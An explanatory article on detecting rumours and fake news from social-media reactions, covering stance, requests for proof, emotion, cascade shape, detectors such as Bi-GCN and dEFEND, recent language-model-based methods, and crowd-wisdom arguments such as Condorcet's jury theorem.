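# Real and simulated social-media reactions as evidence for detecting rumours and fake news

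## Rumours, fake news and the task of detecting them

Rumour and fake-news detection is a branch of computer science that develops methods for judging automatically whether a story circulating on social media is true. These methods use the story's wording, facts established elsewhere and, very often, other people's responses. False stories tend to attract replies that doubt, contradict or mock them, and a program can collect and compare those replies much faster than a fact-checker can investigate the story.

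In the 1940s the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman studied wartime rumours in the United States. *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Aker and colleagues, 2017) recounts that 69% of one group of students believed the losses at Pearl Harbor were worse than officially stated. After President Roosevelt addressed the matter, 46% of a comparable group believed this. Allport and Postman could measure belief before and after, but they could hardly watch people react while a rumour was spreading, since they would have had to recruit participants before it began. Social media platforms routinely record who answered whom, when, and in what words. A crowd signal is any feature of these reactions, such as their emotion, volume or timing, that helps someone judge whether a story is true.

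### Rumours and fake news

A rumour is a circulating claim that nobody had verified when people posted it. It may later prove true or false, or it may never be settled. In November 2014, for example, a rumour spread that the Bern Museum of Fine Arts would accept the Gurlitt collection, modernist art that a dealer's son had kept since the Nazi period. The rumour proved true. That same month, fans queued outside a Toronto venue after a rumour that the singer Prince would give a surprise concert there, but the rumour was false. Both cases come from *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2015), a study of nine news events on Twitter.

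Fake news is a false story presented as news. In 2013, for example, hackers used the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a trusted news agency, to announce falsely that a bombing at the White House had injured Barack Obama, and the report unsettled US stock markets. Fake news can also be a rumour. The hackers' message was an unverified claim in circulation until someone refuted it, and Zubiaga and colleagues list it among their examples of harmful rumours.

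Researchers disagree about whether fake news requires an intention to mislead. *Exploring Text Representations for Online Misinformation* (2024) adopts the philosopher Axel Gelfert's definition, under which the presentation is deliberate and the claims are misleading by design. *Combating Fake News* (Sharma, Qian and colleagues, 2018) counts any false article or message spread through media, whatever the motive. The broader definition suits detection better, because a checker can often establish that a story is false but seldom why somebody wrote it. Most datasets also use the broader definition in practice, since their makers label as "fake" any news item that a checker judged false.

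Researchers use the terms "rumour" and "fake news" loosely. According to *Dataset of Fake News Detection and Fact Verification* (2021), they called separating false news from true "rumor detection" before "fake news" became the popular term, and many still do. *Detect Rumors in Microblog Posts Using Propagation Structure via Kernel Learning* (Ma, Gao and Wong, 2017) equates rumours with fake information in its abstract, but its introduction gives the standard definition, under which a rumour may be true. The labels in a dataset are a better guide to what a system does than the paper's title.

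### Three tasks

Separating three tasks removes much of the confusion. Rumour detection determines whether a post carries an unverified claim. Stance classification determines how each reply treats the claim. Veracity classification determines whether the claim is true, false or still unverified. *Fake News Detection on Social Media* (2017) identifies veracity classification as the rumour task closest to fake-news detection. A good rumour detector would have labelled the Bern museum story "rumour" and a good veracity classifier would have labelled it "true", and these labels are compatible.

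The tasks also require different skills from annotators. Stance is mostly visible in the words, so paid non-experts can label it, but labelling veracity takes investigation. Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga (2018) tested this in *All-in-one*. One of them, who had no training as a journalist, judged the rumours from five large news events and agreed with the professional journalists' verdicts only 60 to 65% of the time.

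Veracity was also harder than stance for automated systems. Derczynski, Bontcheva and colleagues (2017) ran a public contest, RumourEval (*SemEval-2017 Task 8*), with one track for stance and one for veracity. The best stance system scored 0.784, a little above the 0.741 that a trivial program gets by always choosing the most common label. On veracity without outside resources, the best of five systems scored 0.536, below the trivial program's 0.571. The test set held only 28 threads, so the exact ranking means little, but clearly none of the entrants had solved the problem.

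### Threads and stance

A thread is a post together with the replies to it and the replies to those replies. Derczynski and colleagues sort replies into four stances. A reply can support the rumour, deny it, or query it by asking for further evidence. All other replies are comments, which don't clearly help settle whether the rumour is true. *Rumor Stance Classification in Online Social Networks* (2022) also distinguishes this narrower sense of stance from the everyday sense of being for or against something. For example, someone who detests a politician can still deny a false rumour about her.

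Suppose, to invent a case, that somebody posts: "Hearing the harbour bridge is shut, one of the supports has cracked." Five replies follow.

- Ana answers the post with "Police are turning cars back here" (support).
- Ben answers the post with "Who told you this?" (query).
- Chloe answers Ben with "Nobody, I drove across ten minutes ago" (deny).
- Dev answers Chloe with "You can't have, it closed at noon" (support).
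- Elif answers the post with "Ugliest bridge in the country anyway" (comment).

The thread forms a tree with the original post, often called the source post, as its root. Two of its three branches are single replies, from Ana and Elif, and the third runs from Ben to Chloe to Dev. The structure matters because Dev supports the rumour by disagreeing with Chloe. A program given only his words could easily label them a denial. For this reason Zubiaga and colleagues had their annotators judge each nested reply twice, once against the post directly above it and once against the source post.

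Even so, people find the labelling difficult. In the same study, individual annotators matched the majority judgement on support 81.1% of the time for source posts but only 62.2% for replies. The labels are also unevenly distributed. Kochkina and colleagues counted 3,685 comments and only 415 denials among the 5,568 tweets in the RumourEval data.

Real trees are mostly shallow, like the invented one. In *Avoiding Over-smoothing in Social Media Rumor Detection with Pre-trained Propagation Tree Transformer*, Cui and Jia (2026) found that 71% of the replies in one widely used Twitter collection, and 64% in another, answer the source post directly. Propagation covers shares as well as replies. It is the record of who shared or answered a story, in what order and in response to whom. In the propagation trees of Ma and colleagues, every retweet or reply is a node that holds the user's details,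 the text and the delay since the source post.

### What a detector can go on

The text is the easiest source of information to obtain. Sharma and colleagues report findings that fake articles have longer titles with more capitalised words than real ones, and shorter, more repetitive bodies. These features are evidence about who wrote a story and only indirectly about whether it is true, since a careful liar can avoid them and an excitable eyewitness may share them. Often the text does not contain enough information to decide. For *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024), Thibault, Curtis and colleagues asked eight expert annotators and an AI annotator whether claims from 29 datasets were possible to judge. All nine found that at least half were not, unless one looked up further evidence. Some claims could not be judged even then. For example, nobody can check a report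 that "the senator" said the earth is flat without knowing which senator.

Outside facts are the most direct source of evidence. They include official statements, reference works, web searches and the archives of fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact. But somebody has to establish the facts first, and this takes longer for false rumours, which matter most to detect. Zubiaga and colleagues found that the median true rumour on Twitter took about 2 hours to resolve, while the median false one took over 14.

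The remaining evidence is people's reactions, which Sharma and colleagues consider a stronger signal than the text of the story. Many detectors take whole threads as input. A reply can bring in outside facts. Chloe's denial, for example, is evidence about the bridge because she says she has just crossed it, and another user might link to a police notice. But many replies rest only on the replier's impression of the story, and a detector needs a way to judge how much weight to give a reply of either kind.

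### When a reaction is evidence

An observation is evidence about a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false, or the reverse. Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. With the odds stated in favour of the story being false:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(observation given false) / P(observation given true)

The prior odds express how likely falsehood seemed before the observation, and the posterior odds express how likely it seems afterwards. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio.

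Suppose a denial is twice as likely to appear under a false story as under a true one. If a story is as likely to be false as true, the prior odds that it is false are 1 to 1. One denial moves them to 2 to 1, which raises the probability that the story is false from 50% to 67%. The result depends heavily on the prior odds. If only one in ten stories from a source is false, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and the same denial moves them to 2 to 9, a probability of only 18%.

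The absence of a denial can also be evidence. If, for example, 40% of false stories and 20% of true ones draw a denial within the first hour, then 60% of false stories and 80% of true ones do not. An hour without a denial therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.75 and lowers the probability that a story is false from 50% to about 43%.

A reply can be evidence even if the person who wrote it is not well informed. Mockery is evidence if false stories attract more of it than true ones do. If people deny true and false stories equally often, the ratio is 1 and a denial is not evidence, however confident it sounds. If two people judged separately and both denied a story, their ratios would multiply and take the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%, but if the second person merely repeated the first, the odds would stay close to 2 to 1. The ratio for the same wording can also change with time. Ma and colleagues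 suggest that a questioning reply posted very early may point to a false rumour, while a similar one much later may only mean that the matter is unresolved.

### Datasets and scores

To estimate such tendencies, researchers need stories already known to be true or false. PHEME is a collection of Twitter threads about nine news events, including the 2014 Sydney café siege and the 2015 Germanwings crash. Journalists identified the rumours among widely shared posts and, where they could, determined whether each was true. The extended version that Kochkina and colleagues released has 6,425 threads, of which 2,402 are rumours: 1,067 true, 638 false and 697 unverified. A small subset also has stance labels for individual tweets, so PHEME has labels for all three tasks.

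Twitter15 and Twitter16 contain 1,490 and 818 source posts with their propagation trees, in four classes of nearly equal size: non-rumour, true rumour, false rumour and unverified rumour. Ma and colleagues took the verdict on each story from debunking websites and then adjusted it to the individual post, so a post that denies a false rumour is labelled "true". This is reasonable, but it means that a post's label may be the opposite of the verdict on its story.

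Weibo21 contains 4,488 fake and 4,640 real news items from the Chinese platform Sina Weibo, along with their comments. The items cover nine domains, including health, finance and disasters. GossipCop consists of celebrity news, labelled largely according to the verdicts of a fact-checking website of the same name. The misinformation in LLM-mis, unlike that in the rest, was written by language models.

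Accuracy is a poor measure when the classes are uneven in size, and many papers report macro F1 instead. Precision is the share of the detector's verdicts for a class that are right, and recall is the share of the class that the detector finds. The F1 score for the class is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro F1 is the simple average over the classes, from 0 to 1. In the five largest PHEME events, 51.1% of the rumours are true, so a program that always answers "true" has an accuracy of 0.511. Its F1 is about 0.68 on the true class and zero on the other two, which gives a macro F1 of 0.226. The best model of Kochkina and colleagues had a slightly lower accuracy, 0.492, but a macro F1 of 0.396, and it is more useful because the program that always answers "true" never finds a false rumour.

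### Early detection

Scores of this kind usually describe finished threads. Early detection means judging a story when it has few or no reactions, which is when a warning would do the most good. At that point, as Sharma and colleagues note, only the story's content is available. Because a detector built on replies has no input in a story's first minutes, researchers have begun to use language models to write the missing reactions. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict which words come next, and it can write a reply in the style of any social-media user described to it.

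## What replies and sharing patterns reveal about a story

Replies written by a language model can stand in for real ones only if the real ones carry information about whether a story is true. Researchers have looked for that information mainly in the stance people take, their requests for proof, the emotions they express, the timing of their responses and the branching pattern of shares. Each could plausibly help indicate whether the story is true, but any of them can be misleading.

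### Stance in the Chilean earthquake

A magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off the coast of Chile on 27 February 2010. Over the next few days, people used Twitter to share tsunami alerts, road conditions and news of missing relatives, along with some false rumours. Mendoza, Poblete and Castillo (2010, *Twitter under crisis*) used the episode to find out whether people react differently to true and false reports. The same researchers summarise the study in *Predicting information credibility in time-sensitive social media* (Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete, 2013).

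The researchers started with 4,727,524 tweets and picked out seven reports that reliable sources later confirmed and seven rumours that proved false. The true reports included a tsunami at Iloca and Duao, which the authorities at first failed to acknowledge, and the false rumours included the death of the singer Ricardo Arjona. For each case, the researchers sorted between 42 and 700 distinct tweets by whether they affirmed the report, denied it, questioned it or did none of these. About 95% of the tweets on the true reports affirmed them. About half of the tweets on the false rumours denied them, and questions were also more common.

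These figures imply that a denial is strong evidence that a story is false. If half of the tweets about a false rumour deny it, and at most 5% of those about a true report do, then a denial in a randomly chosen tweet has a likelihood ratio of at least 10. A ratio of 10 would raise the probability that the story is false from 50% to 91%. False rumours probably attract more denials because a rumour about a particular town or a famous person soon reaches somebody who knows it is false.

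But the sample is only fourteen stories, and the researchers chose them by hand, partly from their own knowledge of the crisis. A false rumour that nobody ever exposed could not have entered the list. The researchers collected tweets over four days, and the published percentages do not separate those posted before the facts came out from those posted afterwards. Someone who denies a rumour after an official statement may only be repeating the statement, and by then a detector could have used the statement itself.

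### Stance before and after the facts come out

Zubiaga and colleagues studied nine news events and compared support for rumours with denial before and after each story was settled. Where they could, journalists marked the tweet that settled the story, the "resolving tweet". Paid annotators labelled the stance of the replies in 330 threads, of which 159 concerned true rumours, 68 false ones and 103 rumours that nobody settled. The researchers counted requests for more information as denials and left out plain comments.

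Before the resolving tweet, people tended to support both true and false rumours. The median support score was 0.156 for true rumours and 0.067 for false ones, a small but statistically significant difference. Afterwards, the medians fell to 0.021 for true rumours and −0.072 for false ones, so the gap stayed about the same. The paper's formula divides supporting tweets by the total of supporting and denying tweets, which cannot give a negative number. The published values are probably some kind of net balance, and their order is more reliable than their size. Denials outnumbered support only for false rumours that someone had already debunked.

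A detector that checks whether most people deny a claim would therefore have missed most of these false rumours while they were still unverified. It could also go wrong later, because denials became more frequent even after journalists had marked a rumour as true. Zubiaga and colleagues suggest that people who accept a confirmation see no need to repeat it, which leaves the sceptics more prominent in the thread.

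In some events, few users dispute false rumours. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombings, tweets supporting three false rumours outnumbered tweets against them by 44 to 1, 18 to 1 and 5 to 1, according to an analysis by Starbird and colleagues that Zubiaga and colleagues recount. *Towards Detecting Rumours in Social Media* (2015) cites the same ratios as evidence that Twitter does not reliably correct itself. In Chile, the overall ratio for false rumours had been roughly 1 to 1. Stance clearly carries information in some events, but a ratio estimated from one event may be badly wrong for the next.

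### Requests for proof

People often ask for a source when a claim surprises them or arrives without one, so their questions might reveal a doubtful story before anyone is in a position to deny it. Zhao, Resnick and Mei built a detector on this idea in *Enquiring Minds* (2015). Their program searched Twitter for a few phrases that people rarely use except to express doubt about a fact, such as "Is this true?" and "Really?". It grouped similar posts containing these phrases into clusters, added other posts on the same topic, and ranked the clusters by how likely they were to contain a disputed factual claim. On a typical day, about a third of the top 50 clusters were rumours, which the researchers considered good enough for a human analyst to sift through.

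The method works on clusters of posts because very few people ask whether a claim is true. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of posts about a disputed claim contain one of the phrases, compared with 0.1% of posts about anything else. If people write independently, the chance of finding at least one such question among 200 posts is 98% for the disputed claim and only 18% for an undisputed one.

Zhao and colleagues set aside whether a rumour was true. A question shows that somebody doubts a claim, but people doubt plenty of true claims. Popular topics are also more likely to draw questions because more people post about them. In the invented example, an undisputed topic with 2,000 posts would have an 86% chance of drawing at least one question.

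*When Visibility Outpaces Verification* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 865 threads from two Reddit forums about AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks for a user. The study searched the comments for web links and words such as "source", "proof" and "evidence", so its measure covers both asking for evidence and giving it. In one forum, 33.0% of the highest-scoring quarter of threads contained such a comment, compared with 16.1% of the rest. Where there was one, it first appeared after a median of 4.21 hours in the popular threads and 0.34 hours in the others.

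Shi and DiFranzo suggest that people who see a popular post assume others have already checked it. Part of the delay in asking for a source may instead reflect how long threads last, since a thread that ends within an hour cannot receive its first request in the fifth. The study did not examine whether the claims were true. A detector that relied on the number or timing of these requests could easily end up measuring a post's popularity instead of whether it is true or false.

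Whether people offer evidence is not a simple guide to whether a rumour is true. In the PHEME threads, Zubiaga and colleagues recorded whether each tweet that took a position offered evidence, such as a link, a picture, a quotation, a first-hand account or an argument. Before the rumours were resolved, the median share of these tweets offering evidence was 0.89 for rumours that proved false and 0.85 for those that proved true. People also sounded about equally certain about both. A link posted under a story is therefore little help in judging the story unless someone opens it.

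### Emotion and timing

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral carried out a far larger study in *The Spread of True and False News Online* (2018). They traced about 126,000 cascades that spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, involving about 3 million people. A cascade begins with one person's post and includes everyone who passes that post on. Six fact-checking organisations had investigated the stories, and their verdicts agreed in at least 95% of cases.

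Replies to false stories expressed more fear, disgust and surprise, while replies to true ones expressed more sadness, anticipation, joy and trust. Vosoughi and colleagues also found that false stories differed more from what users had recently seen. A connection between emotion and truth is plausible, because someone who makes a story up can choose its details for their effect, while a reporter has to work with what happened. But true stories can also be shocking. In March 2015, a co-pilot deliberately crashed a Germanwings airliner in the French Alps. A detector that had learned to associate horror and disbelief with falsehood could have classed that report as fake.

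True stories also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Novelty may again be the reason, since people like to pass on what their friends have not yet heard. In breaking news, however, Zubiaga and colleagues found that tweets supporting a still-unresolved rumour received somewhat more retweets when the rumour turned out to be true than when it turned out to be false. For both true and false rumours, the sharing came in a burst that faded in less than 20 minutes.

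The two results need not conflict, because one sample covers stories of every kind that fact-checkers chose to investigate, and the other covers unresolved claims during a handful of events. Together, they make it risky to treat fast sharing as a general sign of falsehood. The timing of shares can also reflect what people have since learned. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, a rumour spread that the rain might contain harmful chemicals, and sharing fell once corrections appeared. A sudden drop in sharing can therefore be a sign of a correction, but people may just as well have lost interest.

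### The shape of the sharing tree

If a celebrity posts a story and a thousand followers share it directly, the cascade of shares looks like a star. If each person persuades one or two others to share it, the cascade looks more like a branching chain. Researchers describe these shapes by their depth, the largest number of steps from the original post to any share, and their breadth, the largest number of users at any one step. They also use structural virality, the average distance between all pairs of users in the cascade. In a star of five people, four pairs are one step apart and six pairs are two steps apart, so the average is (4 × 1 + 6 × 2) / 10 = 1.6. For five people in a single chain, it is 2.0.

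Vosoughi and colleagues found that false stories spread deeper, more broadly and to more people than true ones, and had higher structural virality. The top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true stories rarely reached more than 1,000. False stories may therefore spread in a distinctive pattern, perhaps because they depend on persuasion from person to person, and a detector could learn to recognise that pattern.

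Juul and Ugander (2021) tested this conclusion in *Comparing Information Diffusion Mechanisms by Matching on Cascade Size*. They objected that these measures depend on cascade size. A cascade of two people cannot be more than one step deep, and a cascade of 10,000 has many more chances to grow a long branch. If false cascades are larger, they will also be deeper on average, even if they spread by the same process as true ones. When Juul and Ugander compared true and false cascades of equal size in the data of Vosoughi and colleagues, the differences in shape almost entirely disappeared.

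Matching cascades by size does not always remove differences in shape. When Juul and Ugander applied the same approach to cascades of videos, pictures, news and petitions, differences remained. For true and false news, the data fit a simpler account in which both spread in much the same way, but each exposure to a false story is a little more likely to lead to another share. The finding that false stories reached more people still stands. Size is an awkward feature for a detector, though, because a cascade becomes large only after the story has reached the people a warning was meant to protect. A false report from an account with millions of followers would also probably produce a broad, shallow cascade, in which most people share the original post directly, much like true news from the same account.

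### How a detector processes a thread

In the studies so far, researchers chose one feature at a time to examine. A neural network can instead learn from labelled threads which combinations of words and reply links go with each label. A widely used example is Bi-GCN, which Bian, Xiao and colleagues described in *Rumor Detection on Social Media with Bi-Directional Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020). It works in four steps.

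1. **Encode each post.** The program turns the source post and every reply into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the words. Bian and colleagues used word frequencies, and later systems often take the vectors from a language model.
2. **Pass information along the tree.** The program updates each post's vector by mixing in the vectors of its neighbours. One network passes information down from each post to the replies beneath it, and a second passes it up from the replies. Both do this twice.
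3. **Pool the posts.** The program averages the vectors of all the posts in each network and joins the two averages, so that a thread of any length becomes a single vector of fixed length.
4. **Classify the thread.** A final layer converts this vector into a probability for each label, such as "true rumour" or "false rumour".

During training, the program compares these probabilities with the correct labels and adjusts its weights to reduce the error. The second step is, in simplified form:

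H′ = ReLU(A H W)

H holds one row of numbers for each post. A records which posts pass information to which, and links each post to itself. W contains the weights the network learns, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero.

This can help with replies like Dev's in the harbour bridge thread, which supported the rumour by contradicting Chloe's denial. Suppose each reply scores 1 if it contradicts somebody and 0 if it doesn't, and s is its score plus the score of the post it answers. Chloe has s = 1 + 0 = 1, because she contradicts the rumour in answer to Ben, who only asked a question. Dev has s = 1 + 1 = 2. A network can learn to compute ReLU(s) − 2 × ReLU(s − 1), which gives 1 for Chloe, counting her as a denier, and 0 for Dev, who counts as a supporter. A further reply that agreed with Chloe would have s = 0 + 1 = 1 and would correctly count as a denial. Nobody programs this rule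 into Bi-GCN, and a trained network may well use something cruder, but the reply links make it possible to learn such a rule.

Two rounds of passing carry information only two steps. On the way up, the source post receives information from Ana, Ben and Elif in the first round and from Chloe in the second, but none from Dev. The pooling step compensates by including Dev's own vector. Bi-GCN also attaches a copy of the source post's vector to every reply, which lets the network compare each reply with the claim.

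More rounds would extend the reach, but they cause over-smoothing, in which the replies' vectors become hard to tell apart. Cui and Jia tested networks in which information flows along each link in both directions at once. Most replies answer the source post directly, so any two of them are only two steps apart, and after two rounds each one's vector includes information from all the others. In these experiments, accuracy peaked at two or three rounds and then declined. Keeping the upward and downward flows in separate networks, as Bi-GCN does, gave clearly better results than using either flow alone.

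### Comments weighed against the article

Bi-GCN works from a short post and its replies. A news article has many sentences, and a useful comment may concern only one of them. Shu, Cui and colleagues designed dEFEND for this case in *dEFEND: Explainable Fake News Detection* (2019). The model learns how much weight to give each sentence in an article and each comment on it.

The program first encodes every sentence and every comment as a vector. It then computes a table of scores, one for each pair of a comment and a sentence, which express how strongly the two are related:

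F = tanh(CᵀWS)

C contains the comment vectors, S contains the sentence vectors, W is again a set of learned weights, and tanh squeezes each score into the range from −1 to 1. From this table the program derives one set of weights for the sentences and another for the comments, each adding up to 1. This is called co-attention because each group's weights depend on the other group. The program then uses these weights to average the vectors in each group, joins the two averages and classifies the article from the result.

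Suppose the rumour about the harbour bridge had appeared as an article with a sentence about a cracked support, one about the bridge's history and one about traffic. The model might give a high weight to both the sentence about the support and Chloe's comment that she had just driven across. Ideally, it would give very little weight to Elif's remark that the bridge is ugly. The ranking also serves as an explanation because it shows which comments counted most.

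On articles from PolitiFact and GossipCop, dEFEND beat seven earlier detectors by at least 5.33% in F1. It was also better than earlier methods at picking out comments that people considered good explanations of why an article was fake. However, a high weight means only that a comment helped the program predict the labels in its training data. If mocking comments are common under fake articles in that data, a joke can receive a high weight even though it contains no information about the facts. dEFEND also ignores who answered whom, so it cannot directly detect that somebody like Dev was contradicting a denial.

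### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Recent detectors score higher on the same collections of finished threads. Cui and Jia's system, P2T3, replaces the graph network with a transformer, the type of network that underlies current language models. It splits the tree into separate conversations, each running from a direct reply down to the last answer, and tags every post with its conversation and its depth in the tree. It is first trained on more than 200,000 unlabelled threads from each platform to learn which replies tend to go with which source posts. P2T3 reached an accuracy of 0.874 on Twitter15 and 0.911 on Twitter16, compared with 0.844 and 0.880 for Bi-GCN in the same tests. Without the tags, its accuracy on Twitter15 fell to 0.803, below Bi-GCN, so much of its advantage evidently depends on information about how the replies fit together.

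*LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection via Virtual Node Induced Edge Prediction* (Tao, Wang and Jiang, 2026) adds a language model to a graph network. For each path from the source post down to a reply, the language model estimates how likely the source post is to be a rumour. The method then adds an artificial "rumour" node to the tree and links it to the replies with high estimates. The graph network predicts whether the source post should also be linked to this node. This raised Bi-GCN's accuracy from 0.824 to 0.842 on PHEME and from 0.963 to 0.988 on a large Weibo collection.

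The PHEME result is for detecting rumours, not for judging whether they are true. Tao and colleagues also split the threads at random, so threads about the same event appear in both the training and the test data, which can inflate a score. They also did not restrict the system to the first minutes of a conversation.

Zeng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Few-Shot Early Rumor Detection with Imitation Agent*, studied how much of a conversation a detector needs. A language model gives the verdict, and a small second network, the agent, processes posts as they arrive and determines when the model should give it. To train the agent, the researchers recorded the language model's verdict after every post in 50 labelled examples. They rewarded the agent for imitating two stopping patterns, one at the first correct verdict and the other at the point after which the verdict stayed correct.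 They also trained it to avoid stopping points that led to a lasting error. The macro F1 scores below are for telling rumours from non-rumours with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, as the language model.

| Dataset | First post only | Posts up to the agent's stopping point | Average share of posts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHEME | 0.604 | 0.646 | 21% |
| TWITTER | 0.535 | 0.702 | 53% |
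| BEARD | 0.445 | 0.546 | 55% |
| Twitter-COVID-19 | 0.578 | 0.586 | 37% |

The gain from later posts is large on TWITTER, a collection of events from a fact-checking website, and on BEARD, a collection made for early detection. It is modest on PHEME and too small to mean much on the pandemic data. The agent also had trouble with new subjects. When Zeng and colleagues tested it on the pandemic posts, it scored 0.521 after training on PHEME and 0.546 after training on TWITTER. Using only the first post gave a higher score, 0.578, and required no training. Earlier systems for early detection scored lower than the agent in this test, between 0.316 and 0.482.

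Gupta, Gorle and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Growth of Social Media Information Cascades*, tested whether early replies can separate true rumours from false ones in the harder case of an event the detector has never seen. They used 563 PHEME threads with at least 15 replies, 414 about true rumours and 149 about false ones. The fifteenth reply arrived after a median of 28.8 minutes. A small language model labelled the first 15 replies in each thread by stance, emotion and type of remark. A simple classifier then learned from some events and ranked the threads from the others.

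Gupta and colleagues measured the ranking by ROC-AUC, the probability that the classifier places a randomly chosen true rumour above a randomly chosen false one, for which guessing gives 0.5. The classifier scored 0.538 using the mix of stances, emotions and remarks, and 0.539 using the timing of the replies and the shape of the tree. With all 1,217 features, including patterns in which kind of reply follows which, it scored 0.492, no better than chance. True and false rumours appeared fairly well separated when the researchers selected ten features and fitted them to the whole collection, without holding any event back, but most of that separation probably came from peculiarities of those particular events.

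A stronger language model might label the replies more accurately, and 149 false rumours from a few events is a small sample. But the result fits what Zubiaga and colleagues found in the same collection a decade earlier, which was that people supported most rumours that were still unresolved. Gupta and colleagues also added the language model's assessment of whether each reply was factually accurate, which raised the figure from 0.538 to 0.562. Even that small gain is hard to attribute to the replies, because the events date from 2014 and 2015 and the model may have been trained on later texts that reported how they turned out.

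## When a crowd's judgement can be trusted

People tended to support the unresolved rumours in PHEME whether or not they were true, but crowds can also be very accurate. In *A Modest Ox*, Sanderson and Tucker (2021) describe the best-known case, involving the statistician Francis Galton in 1907. Visitors to a country fair guessed the weight of an ox. Nobody got it right, but the average of the guesses was only one pound out. Judging news differs from this case because people who invent news stories try to make them believable.

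The argument for trusting a crowd depends on three conditions, and a comment thread can fail to meet all of them. The crowd's members must be right more often than chance. They must make their errors independently, so that their mistakes tend to offset one another. Their views must also be combined fairly, without counting one person five times or ignoring everyone who stayed silent.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

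In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, worked out how reliable a majority vote is when voters are competent and independent. Suppose an odd number of people, n, vote on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a story is false, and each is right with probability p. The probability that the majority is right is

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

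C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly k people are right, and adding the terms for every k that is a majority gives the probability that the majority is right. According to *Jury Theorems* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this probability rises with n and approaches 1 if p is above one half.

If eleven voters are each right 60% of the time, the sum runs from six correct votes to eleven and gives the majority about a 75% chance of being right. With 101 such voters, the chance rises to about 98%. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. A majority of eleven is then right about 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2%.

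A crowd that is usually wrong can still provide evidence. If a majority is right 25% of the time on true and false stories alike, it labels 25% of false stories and 75% of true stories as false. Its verdict of "false" then has a likelihood ratio of one third, so it makes the story more likely to be true. A detector could reverse the verdict, but this requires knowing beforehand that the story is of a kind that fools most people.

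Equal votes are not always the best way to combine opinions either. Suppose one person is right 90% of the time and two others are right 55% of the time. A majority of the three is right about 75% of the time, so the first person would do better alone. Bayes' rule handles this better by weighting each opinion by its likelihood ratio. If people are equally reliable on true and false stories, this ratio is p / (1 − p), where p is the person's chance of being right. It is 9 for the first person and about 1.22 for each of the others. If both of them disagree with the first person, the odds still favour the first person's view by about 6 to 1. In the harbour bridge thread, Chloe's denial deserves extra weight for the same reason, provided she really has just driven across.

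### What dependence does to a crowd

People in a thread read one another's replies, and some repeat them. In a classical model that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Boland and colleagues, each voter copies an opinion leader, who also votes, with some probability. Suppose the leader is one of the eleven voters who are each right 60% of the time on their own, and the other ten copy the leader half the time and judge for themselves otherwise. When the leader is right, each follower is right 80% of the time and the majority is almost always right. Each follower's accuracy falls to 30% when the leader is wrong, and the majority is then almost always wrong. Overall, the majority is right about 62% of the time, barely more often than one voter alone.

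A simple formula expresses this loss as a number of people. Let σ² be the variance of each person's error, a measure of how widely the errors scatter, and let r be the average correlation between two people's errors. The variance of the average error combines n variances and n(n − 1) covariances:

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

For m independent people, the variance of the average would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent voices:

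m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation r is 0, every person counts in full, and if it is 1, the whole crowd counts as one person. With a correlation of 0.2, eleven people count as 3.7 independent ones, a hundred count as 4.8, and no crowd counts as more than five. In the opinion-leader example, the average correlation is about 0.30, so the eleven voters count as 2.8. The formula covers only errors that scatter around the truth. If everyone leans in the same direction, the average does too, however large the effective number is.

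Dependence causes the same problem when a detector adds up denials. If a story is initially as likely to be true as false, five independent denials, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, raise the probability that it is false to 97%, while five copies of one denial raise it only to 67%. A detector that treats the copies as independent will greatly overestimate the probability that the story is false, and this will happen most often when many people repeat a popular remark.

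Preventing people from copying one another would not make them fully independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even secret votes are correlated if voters have seen the same evidence or share the same concepts and habits of thought. In a simple example, every story comes with a photograph, which is genuine for 80% of stories and misleading for the rest. Each person judges correctly 70% of the time when the photograph is genuine and 30% of the time when it is misleading, so one person is right 62% of the time overall. A very large crowd is right whenever the photograph is genuine and wrong whenever it is misleading, so its accuracy approaches but cannot exceed 80%, even though the correlation between two people's errors is only about 0.11.

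Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a jury theorem for crowds whose members share evidence, and concluded that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". A crowd's accuracy is limited by the proportion of cases in which the shared evidence points to the right answer. That proportion may be fairly low for false stories that spread widely, since a story with a convincing fake photograph probably spreads further than one with a poor fake.

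### How well ordinary people judge news

People do better than chance on some stories but not on others. Stöckel, Stöckli and colleagues tested people in Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom on real posts about 47 topics. According to the University of Exeter's *Social media comments can act as “quick warning signals” against misinformation*, most of the false stories fooled at least three in ten participants, and some fooled around half. A majority vote would have caught many of these stories, but it would have done no better than chance on those that around half the participants believed.

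Combining the judgements of a small group can work well. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,128 Americans to rate the accuracy of 207 articles from Facebook. Facebook's software had selected for articles that concerned civic or health topics, were spreading widely or seemed likely to be false, and one of the signs it used was disbelief in the comments. Each participant read the headline and opening of 20 articles, spending about 36 seconds on each. Half of the participants also saw who had published the article. Three professional fact-checkers researched all 207 articles for comparison.

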